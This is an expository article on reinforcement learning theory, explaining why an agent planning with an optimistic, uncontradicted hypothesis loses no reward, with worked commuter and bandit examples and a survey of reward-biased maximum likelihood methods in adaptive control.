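# Unrefuted optimism: why a reinforcement learning agent can act on a wrong model without loss

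## What does it mean for a learning agent to act on a wrong hypothesis?

Unrefuted optimism is a rule for choosing actions in an environment that a learning agent does not yet understand. The agent plans with the most favourable model that its experience has not contradicted. If later experience contradicts that model, the agent learns something. Otherwise, it gets at least as much reward as the best possible policy would have earned, even if the model is false.

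In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) give the fullest account of how such an agent can act on a wrong hypothesis without loss, in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*. If nothing contradicts the chosen hypothesis, they write, "the agent acts optimally even when optimizing for an incorrect hypothesis". They had proved an earlier version, for finite collections of environments without randomness, in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012). Whether a false hypothesis reduces the agent's reward depends on what the hypothesis is false about, which a few definitions make precise.

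### Agent, environment and value

At each time step, an agent chooses an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), the agent is a robot. Its actions move the motors in its limbs and wheels, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor may supply the reward. The history h is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. An environment ν is a rule that assigns a response to every history and next action, either with certainty (a deterministic environment) or as a set of probabilities (a stochastic environment). The true environment, μ, is the one that produces what the agent observes.

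Most of the theory gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The value of policy π in environment ν from history h is then

V(π, ν, h) = the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow h when the agent obeys π and ν supplies the responses. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the value cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The highest value that any policy reaches in ν from h is the optimal value, V*(ν, h), and a policy that reaches it is optimal in ν.

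Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent has to look. Leike defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that carry all but a chosen small fraction of the total weight. For γ = 0.99 and a fraction of one hundredth, this is 459 steps. The usual approximation is 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithm that grows as the tolerated fraction shrinks. For γ = 0.99999, Sunehag and Hutter put the horizon at 100,000 steps, and they point out that no program could simulate that many steps for each plan it considers.

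This literature commonly uses two kinds of environment. The simpler is the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with fixed but unknown odds and chooses which lever to pull next. The reward depends only on that choice. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives another example, a news site that picks a headline for each visitor and counts the clicks.

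In a Markov decision process (MDP), the environment has states, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A driver crossing a town faces roughly this situation. The junction is the state, the turn is the action, and the roads ahead are the same however the driver got there. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. Ortner (2016), in *Optimal Behavior is Easier to Learn than the Truth*, considers an agent that instead has access only to observations and has to work out which of them belong to the same state. For example, a chess-playing robot's camera may deliver two different images of the same board position.

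Sunehag and Hutter require neither structure. In their setting, a response may depend on everything that has happened so far. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) explain in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* that no history occurs twice in such a setting, so the agent cannot estimate the odds in a given situation by returning to it and averaging. It can apply what it learns at one moment to the next only through some hypothesis that connects them.

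### Planning with a hypothesis

A hypothesis is a candidate environment, a complete rule for which observations and rewards follow each history and action. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses the agent considers. The basic results assume that this class contains the true environment μ. This is called realizability.

A hypothesis is consistent with a history if, given the actions the agent took, it predicts exactly the observations and rewards the agent received. A single mismatch refutes a deterministic hypothesis. If the hypothesis includes randomness, an unlikely outcome counts against it without ruling it out.

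An agent plans with a hypothesis ν when it treats ν as true, computes a policy π that maximises V(π, ν, h), and follows π in the real environment μ. The value the agent calculates, V(π, ν, h), may differ from the policy's actual value, V(π, μ, h).

Suppose a commuter can take a motorway to work, for a reward of 0.8 per trip, or a back road, for a reward of 0.5. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, always taking the motorway is worth 8 and always taking the back road is worth 5. The commuter acts on a hypothesis that is right about the motorway but wrongly predicts a reward of 0.7 for the back road. The best plan under this hypothesis is still to take the motorway every day, so the commuter collects the full 8. Each trip brings the predicted 0.8, so the commuter never discovers the error.

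If the hypothesis instead overestimates the back road's reward as 1, the commuter tries the back road, receives 0.5, discards the hypothesis and goes back to the motorway. The commuter loses 0.3 on that one trip.

Both false hypotheses are optimistic, meaning that the best value achievable under each is at least as high as the best value achievable in the true environment. The best value is 8 under the first hypothesis, 10 under the second, and 8 in the true environment. A short proof shows that, in general, an agent can act on a false hypothesis without loss if the hypothesis is optimistic and the agent's observations do not contradict it.

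### On-path and off-path predictions

The first commuter's error persisted because it concerned a road the commuter never drove. A hypothesis makes on-path predictions about what follows the actions the agent takes, and off-path predictions about what would follow the actions it does not take. Experience tests only the on-path predictions, and these quickly become a smaller share of the total as the number of time steps grows. With two actions and ten time steps, there are 2,046 action sequences of length one to ten, and a deterministic hypothesis predicts a response to the last action of each. The agent's actual history tests ten of those predictions.

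More data of the same kind does not help. Leike proves that a broad family of learners, including Bayesian ones that give the true environment some initial probability, correctly estimate the value of their own policy in the long run. The theorem does not cover policies they do not follow. *Exploration Potential* (2016) points out that such a learner's model therefore need not converge to the truth and may never predict the value of the best policy. In the commuter example, suppose the back road's true reward is 1 while the hypothesis still puts it at 0.7. The commuter takes the motorway every day, sees each prediction come true, and gets 8 when 10 was available.

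Even an agent that explores willingly cannot avoid some ignorance about the paths it doesn't take. Ortner constructs a problem with two actions, A and B, and four candidate models, any of which could be true. Two of the models differ only in what happens if the agent starts with B, and the other two differ only in what happens if it starts with A. Because the agent makes its first move only once, there will always be one pair of models it can never tell apart.

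Economists found the same phenomenon in game theory. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player best responds to conjectures about the other players, and the feedback from the player's own moves never contradicts those conjectures. The conjectures may still be badly wrong about moves that nobody makes. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, traces the idea to independent work by Battigalli in 1987 and by Fudenberg and Levine in 1993. According to Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, economists working on both self-confirming equilibrium and bandits emphasise that keeping a false belief can be optimal when experiments are costly.

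This is the source of the exploration-exploitation dilemma. An agent exploits when it takes the action that looks best on present knowledge, and explores when it takes another action to learn what it may reveal. Exploration loses reward whenever the other action proves worse, while exploitation leaves off-path errors uncorrected. The dilemma is worse when the agent plans over a shorter period than the one its designer cares about. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, an agent will play a thousand games of Pac-Man but plans only for the current game. This would do no harm if the agent fully knew the environment. In an unknown environment, it tends to settle on a poor policy because it sees too little benefit within the current game from experiments that would improve its results over the next several hundred.

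The agent also cannot explore for a while, identify the best model and then stop. Ortner notes that when outcomes are random, any finite test leaves some probability δ of picking the wrong model, so an agent that stops testing will, with that probability, keep acting on the wrong model forever.

### How to count the loss

There are two common ways to measure what ignorance costs. The first counts mistakes. Fix a tolerance ε. An epsilon-error is a time step at which the agent's policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, so that

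V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h) > ε.

Here π is the agent's entire way of behaving, including any later change of hypothesis. For the commuter who tried the back road once and then returned to the motorway, the value on that first morning is 0.5 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.7, and the optimal value is 8. The shortfall of 0.3 is an epsilon-error if ε is 0.1, but not if ε is 0.5. The commuter who never discovers the excellent back road falls short by 2 every morning, so for any ε below 2 the number of errors grows without limit.

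The second measure is regret, the reward an optimal policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collected. Ortner defines it as the number of steps times the best achievable average reward, minus the agent's total reward. The unlucky commuter loses 0.2 a day, so the regret after a hundred days is 20. Lattimore and colleagues report that regret is the usual measure for bandits and undiscounted MDPs, and that researchers who discount future rewards more often count errors.

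Regret and the error count can rank the same agents differently. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives the example of drug treatment, where a few severe complications and many minor side effects may add up to the same regret. Suppose one program loses 0.05 on each of a thousand patients, and another loses 1 on each of the first fifty and nothing afterwards. Both have a regret of 50, but if an error is a loss greater than ε = 0.1, the first program has made no errors and the second has made fifty. Regret therefore doesn't show how the loss is spread across patients, while the error count leaves out any shortfall below ε, even one that lasts forever.

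Regret and errors are counted differently, and guarantees on them can also conflict. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can, on every two-armed bandit with win-or-lose rewards, both keep its expected regret growing more slowly than time and guarantee at a fixed confidence that it makes only finitely many ε-errors for small ε. An algorithm that keeps going back to check the apparently worse arm keeps making errors. If it gives up on that arm after finitely many pulls, it will sometimes have given up on the better one, and its regret then grows in proportion to time.

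With this vocabulary, "harmless" has an exact meaning. A wrong hypothesis is harmless at history h if the policy the agent follows because of it loses no reward compared with the best policy from that same history:

V(π, μ, h) = V*(μ, h).

Both sides refer to the true environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a study of agents that learn alongside one another, distinguishes behaviour that is optimal by the agent's own beliefs from behaviour that is optimal in the actual environment. Any agent that plans competently behaves optimally by its own beliefs, including the commuter who misses the better road, but a wrong hypothesis is harmless only if the agent's behaviour is optimal in the actual environment.

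Both sides also start from h, so the comparison is with what the agent can still achieve. Reward already lost does not count, nor do opportunities that an earlier action has permanently closed off. The comparison also covers only this agent's reward. The commuter who wrongly rates the back road at 0.7 loses nothing by it, but a colleague who lives nearer the back road and relies on that estimate may well choose the wrong way to work.

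## Why is a wrong but optimistic hypothesis harmless while nothing contradicts it?

As long as a hypothesis keeps predicting correctly, an agent that follows the plan the hypothesis ranks best earns what the hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis is optimistic, that prediction is at least as high as anything the agent could earn in the true environment. The agent therefore does as well as possible, whatever else the hypothesis gets wrong.

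The argument is easiest to check when the agent considers a finite class of deterministic environments that includes the true one. In that case, no observation can rule out the true environment.

### An agent that uses the best remaining hypothesis

Sunehag and Hutter define an agent for this setting, Algorithm 2 in their 2015 paper. It works as follows.

1. For every remaining hypothesis ν and every policy π, compute the value V(π, ν, h) from the current history h. Choose the pair with the highest value, and call it (π*, ν*).
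2. Take the action that π* prescribes, and record the observation and reward.
3. Delete every hypothesis that predicted a different observation or reward. Only the newest prediction needs checking, because the remaining hypotheses have passed all the earlier checks.
4. If ν* is still in the class, go back to step 2 and continue with the same policy. If not, go back to step 1 and choose again.

The 2012 version, in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, adds a rule that ties go to the hypothesis that comes first in a fixed list. Neither version has a separate exploration phase. The agent always takes the best action under its current hypothesis, and it explores only because some hypotheses predict high rewards in places it has not yet tried.

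Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among three options, A, B and C. Its hypothesis class contains the true environment and two false hypotheses. The last column gives the value of always taking the best option, with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

| | A | B | C | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 |

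The agent starts with Hypothesis 1, which has the highest value, and takes B. It receives 0.2 instead of the predicted 0.9, so it deletes Hypothesis 1. This also removes the hypothesis's large error about C, the best option, without the agent having to discover that error separately.

The true environment and Hypothesis 2 both predicted 0.2 for B, so both remain, and they tie at 8. Suppose the tie-breaking rule favours Hypothesis 2. The agent takes C, receives the predicted 0.8, and keeps taking C forever. It never learns that A gives a reward of 0.5 rather than 0.1, but this does no harm because C is better than A either way. The agent loses only 0.6, on the first step.

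### The inequality

Each deletion removes at least one hypothesis from a finite class, and no hypothesis ever returns, so there must be a last deletion. After it, the agent keeps one pair (π*, ν*) forever. Write π° for the agent's entire way of behaving, including any change of hypothesis it might make, and μ for the true environment. At any history h after the last deletion,

V(π°, μ, h) = V(π*, μ, h)  (the agent keeps to its plan)

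= V(π*, ν*, h)  (nothing contradicts the hypothesis)

= the highest V(π, ν, h) for any policy π and remaining hypothesis ν  (optimism)

≥ V*(μ, h)  (the truth is still in the class).

No policy can have a higher value than the best policy, so V(π°, μ, h) also cannot exceed V*(μ, h), and the two must be equal. This is Theorem 27 in Sunehag and Hutter: for every finite class of deterministic environments that contains the true environment, there is a time after which the agent acts optimally at every step. An inequality of the same form appeared in 1982 in adaptive control, the study of controllers that learn about the system they control.

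Each line depends on a different assumption. The agent must carry out the plan whose value it calculated; otherwise, that value doesn't predict what it will earn.

When nothing contradicts the hypothesis ν*, the plan's real value equals its predicted value. The true environment μ and ν* are both deterministic and produce the same observations when the agent follows π*, so π* selects the same actions in both and collects the same reward at every step. Correct reward predictions alone would not guarantee this, because π* might choose a different action if the observations differed.

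The agent is optimistic because it chose the pair with the highest value. It made that choice at an earlier history, so we must prove that the pair still has the highest value at h. The proof is below.

The inequality relies on the true hypothesis, μ, being in the class, because the highest value over a set of hypotheses is at least as high as the best value under any one of them. The argument would also work with a different hypothesis in place of μ, as long as that hypothesis remained in the class and its best value was at least as high as μ's.

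In the example, all the values in the chain equal 8 once Hypothesis 1 is gone. The chain fails on the first step, when Hypothesis 1 predicts a value of 9 for always taking B, which is really worth only 2. The agent does better than 2 because it drops the plan after one try. Its actual value on the first step is 0.2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4.

### What the remaining hypothesis can still get wrong

The two ends of the chain are equal, so all the terms between them are equal too, which gives V*(ν*, h) = V*(μ, h). A hypothesis that the agent keeps forever is therefore right about the best achievable value and about every observation and reward along the agent's path, and it can be wrong only about what happens off that path.

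The hypothesis can underestimate an untried option by any amount, but it can overestimate one only up to a point, beyond which the agent would prefer that option and test it. Hypothesis 2 could assign A a value of 0 or 0.79 and the agent would still take C. If it assigned A a value of 0.81, the agent would try A, receive 0.5 and delete the hypothesis. Sunehag and Hutter note that a wrong environment may remain in the class however much it differs from the truth on actions the optimistic agent will never take.

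Sunehag and Hutter acknowledge that it may seem strange that the agent can be guaranteed the best plan without testing the others. An action is optimal only if the alternatives are no better, and the remaining hypotheses may disagree about the alternatives. Looking left instead of right might reveal a difference between the hypotheses, and going left might lead to an entirely different future. The agent has no observations that settle what the alternatives would lead to.

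Under every remaining hypothesis, the best available value is at most what the agent is already getting, because the agent would have chosen any hypothesis that predicted more. The true environment is assumed to be in the class, so it is one of these hypotheses, and no untried plan can be better in reality. This conclusion depends on that assumption as well as on the observations, so an agent with the same history but a class that omitted the true environment could not draw it.

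### Why an optimistic hypothesis stays optimistic

The agent ranks the hypotheses when it makes its choice, and may then follow the top one for thousands of steps. Lemma 28 in Sunehag and Hutter shows that in the deterministic case, even as the situation changes, no other hypothesis can come to predict a higher value unless an observation first contradicts the current one.

Suppose the agent chooses (π*, ν*) at history h and follows π* for k steps without a contradiction, arriving at history h′. Let C be the discounted reward it collects on the way. Every hypothesis that remains at h′ predicted exactly these rewards, so all of them agree on C. Now suppose some remaining hypothesis ν′, with some policy π′, had a higher value at h′ than the current pair. Consider the combined policy that follows π* for k steps and then switches to π′. Its value under ν′ at the earlier history h would have been

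C + γᵏ V(π′, ν′, h′) > C + γᵏ V(π*, ν*, h′) = V(π*, ν*, h).

The combined policy, paired with ν′, would have beaten (π*, ν*) at the moment of choice. But (π*, ν*) had the highest value then, so the supposition is false. The original comparison already included any advantage that another hypothesis could have later.

The proof needs the agent to weigh future rewards consistently over time. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give an example of inconsistency in *Time Consistent Discounting*. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent's plans stay the same over time, in every environment, exactly when its later weights on future rewards are proportional to its original weights. Discounting by a constant factor γ meets this condition, since k steps later every weight has changed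 by the same factor γᵏ.

Lattimore and Hutter also show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. In their example, an agent can collect a single reward at any time, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on while it waits. One agent counts only the current step and the next. It prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. It then prefers 3/4 to 2/3 for the same reason, and it keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and collects 3/4. The first agent's model of its environment is entirely correct, and nothing ever contradicts it. The agent earns nothing because it never carries out the plan whose value it calculated. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious trouble of this kind seems rare in practice in game-playing programs, many of which look a fixed number of moves ahead.

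### Keeping a hypothesis or choosing again at every step

Sunehag and Hutter call the agent described so far conservative, because it keeps its hypothesis for as long as it can. A liberal agent repeats the search at every step and may switch to any pair that has the highest value then. By the lemma, the current pair keeps the highest value until something contradicts it, so the liberal agent can only switch between tied pairs. The conservative agent is a liberal agent that settles every tie in favour of the hypothesis it already has.

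In the three-option example, a liberal agent could alternate forever between Hypothesis 2 and the true environment and take C every time. Ties are more worrying when the tied hypotheses lead to different plans, because an agent that keeps switching plans might never reach the rewards that any of the hypotheses predicted.

Discounting prevents the agent from putting off the predicted reward forever by switching. After the last deletion, the reward collected so far plus the discounted value still to come always equals the same total. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the part still to come after t steps is at most γᵗ/(1 − γ), which shrinks towards zero. The agent must therefore collect the whole predicted total in the end, however often it switches.

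Sunehag and Hutter also describe the liberal agent in terms of a composite environment, which responds at each step as the hypothesis in use at that step predicts. If this composite is added to the class, the liberal agent behaves like a conservative agent that has chosen the composite from the larger class. An observation contradicts the composite exactly when it contradicts the hypothesis in use, so switching adds no contradictions. When outcomes are random, a hypothesis can lose its top position without being ruled out, and an optimistic agent then has to choose again at every step.

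### Why a clean record is not enough

The inequality requires the hypothesis to keep predicting correctly after h. Being uncontradicted up to h is not enough.

In an example environment from Sunehag and Hutter, six positions lie in a row, and the agent starts at the left end and moves one position at a time. The left end gives a reward of 0 per step, and each of the four middle positions gives −1. The right end gives +1 under one hypothesis and −1 under the other. With γ = 0.9, walking to the right end and staying there has a value of about 3.1 if the right end gives +1, while staying at the left end has a value of 0. An optimistic agent therefore sets out for the right end.

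Each of the first four steps gives a reward of −1, as the agent's hypothesis predicted. If the right end does give +1, the agent has been acting optimally since the start. If it gives −1, the agent finds out on the fifth step and walks back, having received −1 on each of nine steps when it could have stayed where it was and received 0. After four steps, the agent's history, hypothesis and plan are the same in both cases, so it cannot yet tell whether its hypothesis is harmless or harmful.

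Because of discounting, a hypothesis does not have to remain correct forever to be nearly harmless. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, everything beyond the next ℓ steps is worth at most γ^ℓ/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to a tolerance ε gives

ℓ = log(ε(1 − γ)) / log γ.

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, ℓ is about 44 steps. If the hypothesis predicts the next 44 steps correctly, the agent's value is within 0.1 of the best possible, even if a contradiction comes on the 45th. To prove this, Sunehag and Hutter apply the same chain of comparisons to only the rewards from the next ℓ steps and allow an error of up to ε for all later rewards.

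At any time, either the agent's hypothesis is correct for the next ℓ steps and its current behaviour is nearly optimal, or a contradiction will occur within those steps and eliminate at least one hypothesis. Every shortfall greater than ε therefore occurs within ℓ steps before a contradiction, so the number of such shortfalls can be bounded in advance.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) has a similar condition for tasks where a reward may depend on earlier events as well as the current state. The agent treats each part of its model as unknown until it has enough data on that part. The best policy under its optimistic model is nearly optimal if that policy reaches no unknown part within the effective horizon.

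### How strongly to state the claim

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, had already described these two possibilities for MDPs and for two-player games with fixed total payoffs. Their agent starts with a model in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward, and it replaces these figures with observed ones once it has tried an action often enough. They write that the best policy under this partly fictitious model "is always either optimal or it leads to efficient learning". In a game, the opponent's moves may determine which of the two happens, so the agent often cannot know in advance. Textbooks and surveys had until then presented optimism as a useful trick, and Brafman and Tennenholtz offered their proof as a formal justification.

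Ortner (2008) argues more cautiously, in *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable*, that optimism works because an agent whose hypothesis is not refuted "is doing rather well". Ortner follows the philosopher Karl Popper in requiring that a hypothesis be refutable. Many false hypotheses are refutable, and Ortner prefers the optimistic ones because the agent also does well while they remain unrefuted. Ortner allows random outcomes and counts a hypothesis as refuted when the data make it quite improbable, so "rather well" is about as strong a claim as the argument can support.

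Sunehag and Hutter's *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) makes the stronger claim that if nothing contradicts the hypothesis, "we are still acting optimally". The 2015 paper uses almost the same words. The claim is exactly true for a deterministic hypothesis that nothing will ever contradict, but it is too strong for one that just hasn't been contradicted yet, as the walk along the six positions shows.

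*A Dual Process Theory of Optimistic Cognition* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2014) describes the reward more loosely but the condition more carefully. It says that if no contradiction arises when one acts greedily on an optimistic hypothesis, "then one is well rewarded even if it is wrong". Acting greedily means taking whatever action looks best under the hypothesis. This condition matters because an agent that holds an optimistic hypothesis but follows another plan does not test the predictions that made the hypothesis attractive, and has no reason to expect the reward.

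The argument does not even need a complete model of the environment. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), a candidate f predicts only how much reward is still to come after each observation and action. The paper's algorithm, OLIVE, runs in episodes of fixed length. It selects the remaining candidate with the highest predicted total at the start of an episode, follows the policy which that candidate recommends, and measures the error at each step:

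error at step i = fᵢ − rᵢ − fᵢ₊₁,

where fᵢ is the reward predicted from step i onwards and rᵢ is the reward received. When these errors are added up over an episode, the intermediate predictions cancel, and what remains is the initial prediction minus the total reward. If the errors average zero, the policy earns on average what the candidate predicted.

With perfect measurements, OLIVE never deletes a valid candidate, meaning one that correctly predicts the rewards of its own policy. OLIVE selects the remaining candidate with the highest predicted reward. If that candidate's policy earns the predicted amount, it is at least as good as the policy of any valid candidate, and the agent can stop. Without this optimistic choice, the agent might try a great many valid candidates with poor policies, and the number of episodes it needed could grow exponentially.

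## What goes wrong when the uncontradicted hypothesis is not optimistic?

An agent can act on a hypothesis that experience never contradicts and still lose reward forever, as the commuter who underrated the back road did. This can also happen in the example with options A, B and C if the agent acts on a different false hypothesis.

| | A | B | C | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
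| Hypothesis 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 |

An agent that plans with Hypothesis 3 takes A, receives the predicted 0.5, and keeps taking A. It receives 0.3 less per step than an agent that takes C. Its behaviour has a value of 5 when 8 is achievable, so every step is an ε-error for any ε below 3.

Most of the argument for optimistic hypotheses still applies. The agent keeps following its plan, which earns the 5 that Hypothesis 3 predicts. Only the last comparison fails, because 5 is less than the best value in the true environment.

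A smaller error can do more harm than a larger one. Hypothesis 2 put A at 0.1 instead of 0.5, an error of 0.4, and the agent lost no reward. If a hypothesis put C at 0.49 instead of 0.8, the error would be only 0.31, but the agent would lose 0.3 in reward at every step.

An optimistic agent never acts on Hypothesis 3 while the true environment is in its class, because the true environment has the higher best value. An agent that picks the hypothesis that best fits its data can act on it, a problem control engineers identified in the 1970s.

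### What a controller learns from its own actions

The obvious way to control an unknown system is to estimate a model from the data and then act as if the estimate were true, which is called certainty equivalence. The usual estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate, the hypothesis that makes the observed data most probable.

Mandl (1974) analysed this method for MDPs with an unknown parameter. Mete, Singh and Kumar report in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning* that Mandl proved a convergence result for the case where any two hypotheses make different predictions about every action in every state. Every action then helps the agent tell the hypotheses apart, the estimate converges to the truth, and the average reward converges to the best possible. Mete and colleagues call the condition very restrictive and point out that even bandits violate it. In the example above, Hypothesis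 3 and the true environment agree about A, so an agent that takes A learns nothing about which of them is right.

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, proved that without Mandl's condition the maximum likelihood estimate still converges, but the limit is guaranteed to match the truth only under the actions it recommends. This partial success is called closed-loop identification, because engineers call a system and controller that respond to each other a closed loop. In terms of hypotheses, the estimate becomes correct on-path but may stay wrong off-path.

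One unlucky outcome can cause a permanent loss. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives nothing. The agent knows this, but it considers two hypotheses about action C. Under the true one, C gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and under the false one, with probability 0.1. The agent tries C once and gets nothing. This outcome has a probability of 0.2 under the true hypothesis and 0.9 under the false one, so the false hypothesis now fits the data 4.5 times as well, and the agent switches to A. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about A, so the ratio stays at 4.5 however often the agent takes it. The agent therefore keeps choosing A and loses an average of 0.3 per step forever.

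Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, trace the underlying difficulty to Feldbaum, who observed in 1960 that a controller must both regulate a system and disturb it enough to learn how it behaves. As the controller settles on certain actions, it stops learning about the ones it has given up. According to *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Feldbaum's "dual control problem" is the same problem as the exploration-exploitation dilemma.

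### Why the surviving errors are pessimistic

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, found a way around this obstacle. Their method relies on the observation that the errors remaining under certainty equivalence all lie in one direction.

Their measure of success is the long-run average reward per step. Write J(π, ν) for the average that policy π earns in environment ν, and J*(ν) for the highest average that any policy earns there. Let ν̂ be the hypothesis on which the estimate settles, π̂ the best policy under ν̂, and μ the true environment. Then

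J*(ν̂) = J(π̂, ν̂)  (π̂ is the best policy under ν̂)

= J(π̂, μ)  (closed-loop identification)

≤ J*(μ)  (no policy does better than the best one).

The agent never settles on a hypothesis whose best reward is higher than the true environment's, because it would pursue that reward, fail to receive it, and revise its estimate. If the estimate is too low, the agent has no reason to try the option it underrates, so it doesn't correct the estimate.

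The inequality concerns only the best achievable reward. The hypothesis can still overrate an individual option, as long as another one looks better.

In Sunehag and Hutter's proof, optimism supplies the opposite inequality, and the two inequalities together rule out a loss. Kumar and Becker therefore needed a way to prove the second inequality while keeping the first.

### The reward-biased estimate

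Their solution was to add a bonus for hypotheses under which high rewards are possible. At time t, the reward-biased maximum likelihood estimate is the hypothesis ν that maximises

ℓ(ν; t) + α(t) · J*(ν),

where ℓ(ν; t) is the logarithm of the probability that ν gives to the data so far, and α(t) is a weight that changes over time. Mete and colleagues give a more general version, which replaces J* by any positive, strictly increasing function of it. The controller then takes the action that is best under the chosen hypothesis, exactly as in certainty equivalence.

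α(t) must grow without bound, but slowly enough that α(t)/t shrinks to zero. The earlier example of the unlucky agent shows why both conditions matter.

After the failed try of C, the false hypothesis leads by log 4.5, or about 1.504. The best average reward is 0.8 under the true hypothesis and 0.5 under the false one, so the bonus gives the true hypothesis an advantage of 0.3α(t). If α(t) never rose above 5, this advantage would never exceed 1.5, and the agent would take A forever. If α(t) is the square root of t, the true hypothesis takes the lead at step 26 and the agent tries C again. A single success with C would then put the true hypothesis ahead even without the bonus, because that success is eight times as probable under the true hypothesis as under the false one.

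Suppose instead that C gives a reward with probability only 0.1. Each try of C then adds about 1.15, on average, to the lead of the correct hypothesis. With the square-root weight, the bonus for the other hypothesis is 30 after 10,000 steps, and about 26 tries of C cancel it. With α(t) = t, the bonus is 3,000 and the agent needs about 2,600 tries. It would keep choosing the bad option on roughly a quarter of all steps.

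Both inequalities follow from the two growth conditions. Because α(t) grows more slowly than the amount of data, the data still distinguish between hypotheses that differ in their predictions about what the agent keeps doing. Closed-loop identification therefore still holds, and J*(ν̂) ≤ J*(μ) as before. Hung and colleagues call the change "delicate" for this reason.

The opposite inequality holds because a false hypothesis can fit the data better than the truth only by a limited amount. If its best reward is lower than the true one by d, the bonus gives the truth an advantage of α(t)d. That advantage grows without bound and eventually exceeds any fixed lead. With finitely many hypotheses, there comes a time after which the agent uses none of those with a best reward below J*(μ), so J*(ν̂) ≥ J*(μ). Combining the two inequalities gives

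J(π̂, μ) = J(π̂, ν̂) = J*(ν̂) = J*(μ).

The policy earns in the true environment what the hypothesis predicts, and this is also the most that any policy could earn.

Kumar and Becker could therefore report a performance "precisely equalling the optimal performance achievable" with full knowledge of the system. But their performance measure is lenient. A long-run average is unaffected by anything that happens in a finite period, so a controller could do badly for its first million steps and still count as optimal. It could even return to bad hypotheses forever, as long as the share of steps it spent on them shrank to zero. Researchers have proved bounds on the method's regret only since 2019.

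Mete and colleagues also write that the estimate converges, on average over time, to the true parameter. The chain of equalities does not establish this in general. Hypothesis 2 had the same best reward as the truth and differed from it only about A. The bonus therefore does not favour the truth over Hypothesis 2, and an agent that keeps taking C collects no data that would distinguish them. The argument does establish that the agent's policy is optimal.

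### A controller that underrates its own influence

The same thing happens in systems with continuous quantities. Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and let u be the adjustment to the heating. Suppose that

next x = a·x + b·u + noise,

where a says how much of a deviation persists and b says how strongly the heating acts. The controller wants to keep the long-run average of x² + u² low, which means limiting both the deviations and the effort of correcting them. Engineers call this a linear-quadratic problem. Its solution is a rule of the form u = −k·x, where the best strength k depends on a and b.

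Under such a rule, the next x is (a − bk)·x plus noise. The agent can therefore learn only a − bk from the data, and many pairs of a and b give the same value.

Suppose the true values of a and b are both 1 and the noise has variance 1. The best strength is then about 0.62, with an average cost of 1.62. A controller that uses the false model a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 calculates a best strength of 0.5. With that strength, a − bk equals 0.5 under both the true model and the false one, so nothing ever contradicts the false one. The controller predicts an average cost of 1.67 and incurs exactly that.

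Other false models lead to much worse results. If a controller estimates a at about 0.82 and b at about 0.09, its model implies that the heating has hardly any effect. The controller therefore applies a strength of only 0.2, never learns how well the heating works, and incurs a cost of 2.89, which is 79 per cent above the optimum.

Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, derive the general form of this asymmetry. If the ordinary least-squares estimate converges, the optimal cost under the estimated model is at least as high as the true optimal cost. To correct this, they add a term to the squared prediction errors that penalizes models with high optimal costs. The penalty's weight grows without bound, but more slowly than the logarithm of time.

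Earlier proofs for such systems covered only finitely many candidate models. Each false model could fit better than the truth by only a limited amount, and because there were finitely many, a single limit covered them all. With infinitely many candidates, there may be no such limit, and a slowly growing penalty might never outweigh the best-fitting model's advantage.

Campi and Kumar avoided this problem by comparing the candidates with a substitute for the true model. The substitute uses the least-squares estimate for whatever the data keep testing and the true values for the rest. It converges to the true model, and its fit stays within a bounded distance of the best fit. The penalty therefore overcomes every model whose best cost is too high by more than a fixed margin.

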